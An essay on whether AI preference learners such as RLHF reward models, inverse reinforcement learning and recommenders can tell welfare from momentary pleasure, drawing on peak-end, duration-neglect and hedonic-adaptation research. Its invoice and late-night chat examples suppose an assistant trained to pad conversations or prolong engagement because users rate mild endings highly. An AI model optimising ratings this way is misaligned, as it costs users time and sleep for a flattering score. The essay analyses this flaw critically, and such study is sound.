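# Can AI systems that learn from human choices tell welfare apart from momentary pleasure?

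## What preference learners infer and what welfare could mean

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from choices, ratings or other behavior, and then acts on the result. Examples include a video site that picks the next clip based on past clicks, a navigation app that learns which roads its users like, and a chatbot trained on people's judgments about which of two replies was better. In each case, the designers work backward from what the person did, without a written account of what the person cares about.

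Welfare, or well-being, is how well someone's life is going for that person. People often choose what is good for them, so their behavior is evidence about their welfare. But a click or a high rating can also come from a passing mood, the layout of a screen, or a temptation the person would later disown. For an AI system that observes only behavior, distinguishing these causes is partly a problem of statistical inference. It also raises older questions from economics and philosophy about what makes a person better off and whether an outsider can find that out by watching.

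### From behavior to reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A reward function defines the program's goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation. For some tasks the numbers are easy to choose. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in chess a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that programs playing against themselves under this rule have become better than any human player. The numbers are much harder to choose for a robot that should scramble an egg, and harder still for an assistant that should give good advice.

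In inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a researcher observes behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a driver keeps taking a coastal road that is ten minutes slower than the motorway. A simple reward function for driving might subtract points for minutes and tolls and add points for scenery, with an unknown weight on each. In one standard version of the method, the researcher guesses the weights, computes which routes a driver with those weights would take, and compares them with the real routes. If the real driver sees more coastline than the simulated one, the researcher raises the weight on scenery, and repeats the process until the simulated routes match the real ones.

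Learning a reward function is more useful than simply copying the driver because the function also applies to roads the driver has never taken. Rawat and Rust describe two applications to traffic. Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted an early system to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths they had held back for testing. Researchers working with Google Maps data later fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The taxi figure measures only how accurately the system predicted the drivers' routes, so if the drivers took a slow road out of habit, a good model would predict that road too.

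The problem is also ill-posed, as the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, because several reward functions may lead to the same best behavior. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all routes equally good, so it is compatible with anything the driver does.

Language models get their reward from a different kind of behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which can score any reply. The reward model is usually a language model itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, developers often take a pretrained model, remove its final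 output layer and add a component that outputs a single number. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much from its starting version.

### The noisily rational chooser

To get from marks to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

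P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r(A)−r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A about 1/1.37, or 73%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point lead for A gives about 95%.

In training, developers run the calculation in reverse, starting with the picks and looking for the scores that make them most probable. They do this by minimizing a penalty of log(1+exp(−gap)) for each pair, where the gap is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score. The penalty is 0.31 when the preferred reply scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

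The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, advises against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. This matters for welfare because a reward model can rank two replies correctly even when both leave the reader worse off than no reply would have.

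Behind the formula there is a picture of the person choosing. People usually pick what they value more. They sometimes slip, and they slip more often when the options are close in value. Researchers call such a chooser noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution from physics with the same shape:

P(c) is proportional to exp(β × U(c))

U(c) is the expected value of option c to the person, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. A β of zero describes someone who chooses at random, and the errors disappear as β grows toward infinity (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). With two options and a β of 1, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If one option is better by one point, the person chooses it about 73% of the time with a β of 1 and about 88% of the time with a β of 2. Economists had the same equation,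 and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates reward-model training with the binary logit, a textbook model of choice between two goods.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that the same model also covers inverse reinforcement learning. The formula is identical, and only the set of options changes. An annotator who marks one of two replies chooses from those two, while a driver who demonstrates a route chooses, at least implicitly, from every available route.

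What a learner can infer from a choice depends heavily on the options the person had. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which a robot has to reach a goal and may or may not cross a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal and picks the one that goes around the rug, the robot's designers learn something about the person's view of the rug but nothing about the goal. A full demonstration rules out more possible preferences, because the person could have gone somewhere other than the goal.

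### What the methods take for granted

When used to infer welfare, inverse reinforcement learning and reward modeling both rely on the assumption that people's behavior reveals what is good for them, apart from random error. This assumption combines a descriptive claim with a normative one. The descriptive claim is that people's choices come close to maximizing some reward and that their departures from it are noise. The normative claim is that this reward is the person's good, so a system that increases it benefits the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat both claims as parts of what they call a preferentist approach to AI alignment, and they criticize both.

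Random mistakes average out as the data grow, but errors that someone consistently makes in the same direction end up in the learned reward as if they were preferences. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry whose owner eats Doritos whenever they are available. A designer who assumed those choices showed what the owner wanted would keep the pantry full of Doritos, though the owner might prefer healthier food and give in when a bag is within reach.

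Economists have used a closely related assumption since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory from observed choice. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses. If a shopper could have had either of two baskets and took the first, the shopper has revealed a preference for it. Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice and drop all reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists have largely not followed him that far.

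Most of them did keep the step from preference to welfare. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They observe that economic policy analysis almost always treats the two as identical.

Sometimes it is reasonable to take a choice at face value. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, a legitimate preference that we can respect without a theory of welfare. Their other example is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rated their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice probably reflects confusion about risk, along with whatever it shows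 about her goals. Beshears and colleagues still treat choices as evidence, but they want analysts to say which choices deserve weight and why.

### Choosing, feeling and faring well

The worker's mistake is about facts. A different gap opens between what people choose and how the result feels. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave the two sides separate names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is close to what Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, meant by utility in 1789. (A feeling that someone reports in the moment and one that they judge afterwards can differ as well.)

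They illustrate this with a man who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His decision utility is therefore the same for both, but his experienced utility is lower for the one that shocks him. Because he would use each toaster about half the time, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to his choices would estimate the difference in reward as zero, and more data would only make that estimate more precise.

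Kahneman and colleagues present this case as extreme, but they argue from empirical evidence that people with normal memory also misjudge past episodes and then choose badly among future ones. Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experience. They held that nobody can observe or measure it, and that nobody needs to, since rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. Kahneman and colleagues dispute both reasons. They point out that the loudness of a noise is just as subjective as pain, and that psychologists measure it routinely. However, they think experienced utility is the right measure only where a separate value judgment has found it relevant, which is not the case for every human outcome.

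That value judgment belongs to the philosophy of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry surveys the three families into which its theories usually fall. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of delightful illusions. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because we want to do things, not merely feel as if we had done them. Desire theorists hold that people are better off when they get what they want. This answers the experience machine objection but faces another from Derek Parfit, who imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy. It is hard to see how satisfying these cravings makes a life better. Some desire theorists respond by counting only the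 desires a person would have if fully informed, or by giving priority to desires about the shape of a whole life. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and critics find this élitist.

Of the three views, the desire view fits preference learning best, and the encyclopedia traces its dominance to the rise of welfare economics. Pleasures are inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas choices can be observed. That is a good reason to collect data on choices, but it does little to support the view that being well off consists in getting what one chooses. Likewise, a developer may train on clicks because they are plentiful, but that does little to show that being well off consists in getting what one clicks on.

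### The late-night chat

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A user opens an AI assistant one evening to plan a trip. The conversation moves on to other topics, the replies are funny and attentive, and she is still typing at 1 a.m. She rates each reply highly. The following week, after feeling tired for a few days, she wishes she had gone to bed earlier.

Her clicks show whether, after each message, she chose to write again or close the laptop. If after eleven o'clock she writes again forty times and stops once, the Bradley–Terry formula gives continuing a reward about 3.7 points higher than stopping. Designers of recommender systems often reason this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers in that field model recommendation as showing people what they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that this is also what they find most rewarding.

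Her ratings, by contrast, separate better replies from worse ones. A reward model trained on them would favor whatever the best replies had in common, perhaps wit or a good closing question. But she was only comparing replies, and going to bed was never one of the options. As with the two paths around the rug that both end at the goal, even ten thousand such comparisons would not show whether she would have been better off spending the hour asleep.

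When she feels regret the following week, she is comparing whole evenings, and she prefers the one that ended at eleven. A reward fitted to that preference would penalize the highest-rated replies, at least those that arrived after eleven and kept her at the keyboard.

Her choices that night may reflect her true preferences as much as her later regret does. She may have been lonely that night, and a week later, when she is tired, she may underrate how much the conversation helped. A hedonist would weigh the pleasure of the evening against the misery of the days after it. A desire theorist has to decide whether her desire at midnight or her desire a week later counts. An objective list theorist would count sleep as part of her welfare, and possibly companionship, and would then have to ask whether an AI system can provide companionship.

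In practice, developers mostly collect the middle kind of evidence, people's judgments of replies at the time they receive them. Halpern and colleagues (2026) list demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques among the forms of feedback used, but describe comparison labels as the typical data for reward models in standard pipelines. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes preference learning for language models as largely based on feedback that people give immediately after an interaction, often before they have acted on an answer or checked it. In the paper's two-week trial, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to judge an answer again once it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation. The extension captured 182 conversations, 71 of them with a follow-up. When people revised their trust in an answer,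 they mostly lowered it, but eight people are too few to show how common such revisions are.

Newer training methods do not necessarily change the evidence. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this does not settle whose preferences count. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one common truth. The reward that shaped the late-night user's assistant may therefore come entirely from annotators who compared replies to someone else's question, rather than from her own ratings.

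## Felt, remembered and rated experience

A user who rates a conversation is judging an experience that is already over. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people make such judgments, mostly using short films and painful medical procedures. They found that people's errors tend to go in the same direction, and a system that learns preferences from ratings learns errors of this kind as if they were preferences.

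### Instant, remembered and total utility

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish three measures of experienced utility. Instant utility is how good or bad a single moment feels, measured by the person's report at the time or by physiological signs. Remembered utility is the person's later judgment of how good or bad the whole episode was. Total utility is the sum of the instant values over time. Psychologists can measure instant and remembered utility directly, but total utility is a normative concept, a standard for judging whether a memory of the episode is accurate.

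Consider an amnesiac who has two toasters, one of which gives him a shock at breakfast. The shock lowers the meal's instant utility (how good or bad it feels at each moment) and its total utility (the sum of those moments). But he forgets the shock, so it doesn't affect remembered utility, which guides his next choice.

Kahneman and colleagues give a reason to expect everyone to misremember pain, though less severely than someone who forgets a shock overnight. Pain interrupts an activity that is doing harm, such as standing on a wounded foot. Remembering the pain leads a person to avoid the same situation later, and a rough impression of how bad it got may be enough for that. Rats that have received repeated electric shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they were longer. Since people can learn only from what they remember, an error in memory carries over into their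 next choice.

To say that a memory is in error, one needs rules for adding up moments. Kahneman and colleagues propose three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, does not change the total.
2. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an episode with a part that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before or after.

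They prove that anyone who accepts these axioms, along with some technical conditions, must rank episodes by

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and equals zero at the neutral point. If differences in instant utility are meaningful, so that a step from 2 to 4 is as large as one from 6 to 8, v is not needed and the total is the area under the curve of u(t).

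It follows that the order of moments does not matter, so an hour of pain counts the same in the morning as in the evening. Adding a stretch that is unpleasant throughout also can never improve an episode. Adding a neutral stretch of the same length would change nothing, by the first axiom, and making that stretch unpleasant cannot raise the total, by the second. This second conclusion does not need the third axiom, which is the easiest of the three to doubt.

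### Films, colonoscopies and cold water

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students plotless film clips. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some were aversive, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw half the clips in the long version. While watching, the students moved a sliding knob to report how they felt from second to second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

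The most intense moment and the last one together predicted these overall ratings fairly well. The average of the two correlated with the rating at .77 for pleasant clips and .69 for aversive ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kahneman and colleagues report that, with that average held constant, the correlation between the rating and the clip's length was .06 for pleasant clips and −.02 for aversive ones. Tripling the length of the pleasant clips raised their average rating only from about 50 to about 53 on a 100-point scale. Psychologists call the reliance on the most intense and final moments the "peak-end rule" and the disregard for length "duration neglect".

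Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients undergoing a colonoscopy. Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. The procedures varied widely in length, with a mean of 23 minutes and a standard deviation of 13. The patients' ratings of total pain had a correlation of .67 with the peak-end average, but only .03 with duration.

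Long procedures may differ from short ones in other ways, so correlations alone cannot show how an extra minute affects memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested this effect in a randomized trial of 682 patients, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*. In half the procedures, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the procedure about a minute longer on average. The added time was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. Average pain over the final three minutes was 1.7 out of 10 with the added time and 2.5 without it.

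Patients who had the longer procedure rated the whole experience as less unpleasant than the other patients did, with an average of 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9. The effect is modest, since individual ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 2.5. Over about the next five years, 53% of the patients who had the longer procedure came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found.

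In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and three colleagues extended the question from ratings to choices with a cold-water experiment. In one trial, participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the other trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more as the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 who had reported a clear drop in pain at the end.

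A preference learner that observed only this choice would infer that people like an extra half minute in cold water, but Kahneman and colleagues found no sign of this. All participants pulled their hand out as soon as they could, and nobody described the last part as pleasant. In unpublished experiments, people who saw descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always chose the short one. The participants who had been through both trials were comparing their memories instead, and they remembered the longer trial as milder.

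Later research supports duration neglect more firmly than the peak-end rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 effect sizes and estimated a correlation of .58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, with a 95% confidence interval from .49 to .66. Duration had essentially no effect. However, the average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end did. In the trial with 682 patients, average pain correlated with the ratings at .56, compared with .44 for peak pain alone and .33 for final pain alone.

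A plain average may do well because people keep a running score. In *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) showed participants sequences of seven numbers, each sequence worth the average of its numbers. Some participants had to bid for the sequences, some had to recall the numbers, and some had to be ready to do either. Those who had to be ready for either recalled fewer numbers than those who only had to recall (50% against 61%), but they bid about as accurately as those who only had to bid. Mason and colleagues take this as evidence that people evaluate a sequence while they are memorizing it, even when doing both gains them nothing. Judging numbers is very different from judging pain, and averaging was the correct answer in this task. Still, if people evaluate experiences in a similar way, their evaluations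 would not reflect how long the experiences lasted.

The emphasis on endings also seems to depend on the situation. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the emphasis weakens after somewhere between three and seven weeks. It is also weaker for calm, everyday experiences. When people in three countries evaluated a whole day, the best predictor of their evaluation was their average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

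### What a reward model would learn

In an earlier experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people read reports of someone else's discomfort, which that person had supposedly rated from 0 to 10 every five minutes. Readers judged an episode with ratings of 2, 5, 8 and 4 to be less unpleasant than one with ratings of 2, 5 and 8, even though it had five more minutes of discomfort. The table compares three ways of scoring such episodes, including a much longer one.

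| Discomfort in each five-minute period | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, then ten periods of 4 | 55 | 4.23 | 6 |

The peak-end score averages the worst period and the last one, so it is (8 + 8)/2 = 8 for the first episode and (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for the second.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on judgments like these, and it learns the negative of the peak-end score as its reward. The shorter episode then gets a reward of −8 and the longer one gets −6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this two-point gap means annotators pick the longer episode about 88% of the time. The reward model could predict the annotators' choices accurately and still give the higher reward to the episode with more total discomfort.

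The error grows when a developer trains another system to raise this reward. Going from one mild period to ten leaves the peak-end score at 6 while total discomfort rises from 19 to 55, so the reward doesn't penalize the system for adding more. Much the same problem arises if annotators average all the moments instead, because adding mild periods lowers the average discomfort.

The same could happen with rated conversations, though this is an inference from studies of films, cold water and medical procedures. A user might spend forty irritating minutes getting an AI assistant to correct an invoice. The conversation could end there, or the assistant could add ten minutes of polite, slightly tedious checks that the user does not need. If users rate the longer conversation higher because it ended more mildly, training will reinforce the padding. Cutting the forty minutes to twenty would help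 the user far more, but it might barely change the rating if the worst moment and the ending stayed the same.

The closest evidence in this literature comes from conversations between people. In a 1991 study that Fredrickson and Kahneman summarize, participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions and then gave their impression of the relationship. Their impression closely matched how they had felt during the last session if they believed the relationship was over, but not if they expected to continue on another day. Users asked for a rating as they close the window might therefore give the ending more weight than users asked in the middle of a long project.

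Leaving duration out of a rating can be reasonable. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, written after a dispute about this research, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) agree that someone who is asked how painful a colonoscopy was can properly answer by describing the worst moment. Ariely and Loewenstein also think it usually makes sense to store an impression without duration, because people often know how long the next experience will last, or can leave when they have had enough, and can consider duration then. Kahneman replies that people normally evaluate events one at a time, with nothing to draw their attention to duration, so they will often neglect it in their choices too.

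Ariely and Loewenstein also disagree with Kahneman about the colonoscopy data. They object that only 17% of the patients in the earlier study had received no drugs, and that the drugs can distort the sense of time. Kahneman answers that patients were reporting their pain every minute, and that the doctors, who had taken no drugs, also neglected duration. The objection somewhat weakens the evidence from the patients' ratings, but it does not apply to the film or cold-water experiments.

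A preference learner may make the decision in place of the person who would have taken length into account. The system receives the person's rating and then influences how long the next conversation lasts. A designer could account for length by treating the rating as the average quality of a minute and multiplying it by the number of minutes in the log. Kahneman and colleagues similarly suggest that questionnaires could ask separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average.

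The late-night user rated each reply as it arrived, which is closer to instant utility than a rating of the whole evening. Adding up scores for each reply, or multiplying their average by the number of replies, works only if the scale has a meaningful zero. The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no such zero. Suppose a reward model gives each reply in a ten-reply chat a score of 1, and each reply in a thirty-reply chat a score of 0.5. The totals are 10 and 15, so the longer chat scores higher. Subtracting 1 from every score would leave all predicted comparisons unchanged, but the totals would become 0 and −15, and the shorter chat would score higher. To total her ratings for the evening, a developer would also have to ask her when the chat stopped being pleasant at all. Kahneman and colleagues think people can recognize such a neutral point, much as they can tell when water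 feels neither hot nor cold.

### Total utility as a measure of welfare

Duration neglect harms people only if the total is what matters. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the value of an experience should not depend on when someone evaluates it. Discounting the future favors actions with immediate benefits and long-term costs, and a total that weights all moments equally avoids this bias. Suppose the late-night user gains 3 points of instant utility for each of two hours by staying up, and loses half a point for each of sixteen waking hours the next day. She gains 6 and loses 8, so she would have done better to go to bed. If she judged by the most intense moments, she would remember a delightful evening and a slightly dull day. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that such duration neglect is part of the reason when addicts do not regret their addiction.

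But the total measures welfare only where experienced utility has been chosen as the criterion, and that choice is a separate value judgment. The axioms cannot justify it, because they already assume that only instant utility counts. The choice seems easy to defend for pain during a medical procedure, but not for writing a novel or caring for a sick parent.

It is doubtful that researchers can score even a medical procedure separately from the rest of the patient's life. Kahneman and colleagues deal with the effects of earlier episodes. Whether a strenuous walk is better than reading in the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer, but a measure of how the walk feels already reflects the morning. Effects on later episodes are harder to handle. The extra minute in the colonoscopy trial added discomfort, so it lowered the total utility of the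 procedure alone. But if the milder memory brings a patient back for a later visit and the doctor finds a cancer early, the total over the patient's life may be higher. A researcher can widen the episode to include that visit, but some effects will fall outside any episode shorter than the whole life, and nobody can record instant utility for that long. A pain scale may also miss fear, hope or curiosity that the patient feels at the same time.

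This objection does little to justify choosing the longer trial in the cold-water experiment. That trial had no apparent later benefit, and participants felt more relief after the shorter one.

People may also reasonably care how things end. Ariely and colleagues agree that the most important feature of an experience may be what gave it meaning, such as a marriage proposal during a trip. In *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, Fredrickson (2000) similarly hypothesizes that people's evaluations depend mostly on the moments that carry the most information about themselves. That would fit the conversation study, in which the last session stood out only for people who thought it was final. If order is irrelevant, a friendship that ends in reconciliation is no better than one with the same moments in reverse, ending in a quarrel. A hedonist can answer that the memory of the quarrel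 will keep hurting, and that this later pain belongs in the total. Someone who would still prefer the reconciliation after counting that pain cares about something other than the sum of feelings.

Slightly warmer water has no such meaning, so this reply applies only to some endings. In the invoice example, the user has good reason to care whether the conversation ended with a correct invoice, but much less reason to care whether it ended with a compliment. Either might raise the rating by the same amount, and the rating alone would not show which one had.

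Doctors face a related problem when they prolong a procedure so that patients remember it as less unpleasant. In *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, Armitage (2025) accepts that this could benefit patients by making them more willing to return for screening. But patients would probably want to know about extra pain that has no immediate medical purpose, and they cannot give informed consent if doctors hide it from them. Armitage denies that the practice is just a nudge, meaning a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose, because patients cannot refuse extra time they do not know about. Telling them might weaken the effect, but the trial did not test this.

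Kahneman and colleagues are also wary of overriding people's choices. They think their results weaken one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse their power are better reasons to leave people's choices alone.

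## Hedonic adaptation and what it does to a learned reward

Ratings that people give after an experience contain memory errors. A preference learner could avoid those errors by asking people how they feel in the moment, but a feeling can change while its cause stays the same. A new flat delights its owner for a few months, and then she gets used to it. Psychologists call this fading hedonic adaptation. In its strongest form, known as the hedonic treadmill, people return to their usual level of happiness after almost any change in their lives.

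A developer who sees ratings of a benefit decline therefore has several possible explanations. The benefit may have shrunk, the person may take less pleasure in the same benefit, or they may feel as much pleasure as before but rate it more strictly.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

In the most famous study of adaptation, a small one from 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0.

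The winners' small lead could be chance, but the accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group. Yet an influential 1984 review described all three groups as about equally happy. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter, quotes that review and lists the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, most prizes were too modest to change a life, and nobody has replicated the result. The researchers also questioned each person only once, so they could not measure how anyone's happiness changed over time. According to the chapter, better studies decades later found that winning the lottery does make people happier.

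Evidence on disability has changed too. Richard Lucas used German and British national surveys that follow the same people from year to year. Life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount when people became disabled, and it recovered little afterwards. Many of these people were old and in declining health, so the result is weaker evidence about young people disabled by accidents. Another study found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with life than people who acquired one later. The gap remained even after decades of living with an acquired disability, which suggests that time alone does not produce adaptation. A possible explanation, from Replication Index, is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, while others have to revise an idea they already hold.

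Unemployment lowers life satisfaction for as long as it lasts, and most of the loss disappears when the person finds work. A wedding raises life satisfaction temporarily, but people with a partner remain about half a point more satisfied on a ten-point scale than people without one.

In one housing experiment, how long the benefit seemed to last depended on the question people were asked. Researchers randomly selected very poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay to receive prefabricated houses in place of shacks made of cardboard and tin. The families became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose at first, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months. A preference learner trained on answers to the general question would assign a proper house no value after about two years, while one trained on answers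 about housing would assign it lasting value. Replication Index favors the second interpretation, arguing that people asked about life in general think of work, health and relationships, and rarely of their housing.

The small pleasures that recommender systems supply can fade within seconds. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) collects several experiments that used 100-point scales. Listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. Enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings, and students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. Because these rates differ so much, a developer cannot correct for adaptation by applying one standard discount.

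### Faded feelings or a changed scale

All of these studies rely on people's answers, and people may change how they use the scale. Economists have argued about this because of the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average satisfaction in many countries has stayed flat through decades of economic growth even though richer people report being more satisfied than poorer people. The treadmill explanation is that people's expectations rise with their incomes, so they feel no better, while the rescaling explanation is that they do feel better but now have to feel better than before to give the same score.

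Suppose someone's satisfaction is 6 on a fixed inner scale and the best life she can imagine is a 10, so she reports 6 out of 10. Years later her satisfaction has risen to 7.2, but the best life she can imagine is now a 12. Since 7.2 is 60% of 12, she again reports 6 out of 10. This rescaling hides her gain, and it can also hide a loss. Daniel Kahneman suggested that people with spinal injuries may seem to adapt because they judge their lives by more modest standards (noted in Harrison, 2025, *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*).

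Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use people's memories to try to correct for rescaling. They compare how satisfied people said they were at the time with how satisfied they later recall having been, and after allowing for memory errors, they attribute the difference to a change in how people use the scale. The corrected figures show a substantial rise in Americans' satisfaction between the 1950s and the early 2000s. In Ukraine, average answers were the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures show a significant fall after the Russian invasion.

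These results show what happened if rescaling is the right explanation, but they do not establish that it is. Prati and Senik call the two explanations observationally equivalent and think both may play a part. A defender of the treadmill can say that people misremember their past happiness, because they recall how poor they were and infer that they must have been less happy.

Harrison looked for rescaling without relying on memory. If the scale has stretched, each point on it covers more happiness, so an event that affects people as strongly as before should change their answers less. He examined about 650,000 observations from a German survey between 1991 and 2022, covering new partnerships, moving in together, separation, bereavement and unemployment. The average effect of these events on people's answers fell by about 35%. The method depends on the events still affecting people as strongly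 as they used to. Harrison adjusted for people's ages and for how common each event was, but some events, such as separation, may have become easier to bear for other reasons.

An online essay, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, uses behavior as another check. It argues that if the scale has stretched, the link between how unhappy people say they are and what they do about it should have weakened. It presents this test as evidence against rising happiness, so the newest work points in both directions. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at length about how they arrive at their answers, and they doubt that researchers can take the numbers at face value.

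Star ratings of an AI assistant have the same weakness. A user who gives four stars in January and four in June may have seen no improvement, or a large one that raised their expectations. Side-by-side comparisons of two replies largely avoid the problem, because the user applies the same standard to both, but people can't compare two years of their lives this way.

### Happiness as a response to surprise

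Laboratory studies show in more detail how feelings fade. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people make 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants rated their current happiness with a slider. Their money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance.

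The researchers explained the ratings with this equation:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the sure amount, if the person chose it. If they chose the gamble, EV is its average payout and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the actual payout minus EV. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each term affects happiness, and w₀ is a personal baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 0.61⁵, or 8%, of the effect of a pound won just now.

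*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) lists the estimated weights as 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. A gamble that pays 72 points or nothing with equal chances has an expected value of 36. Winning adds 0.35 × 36 + 0.8 × 36 = 41.4 units to happiness, and losing changes happiness by 12.6 − 28.8 = −16.2. A sure 72 points adds only 37.4, so the same prize brings more happiness when the person might have missed it.

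The equation explained about 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern among 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. FORRT, which records replications, lists a successful one from 2021.

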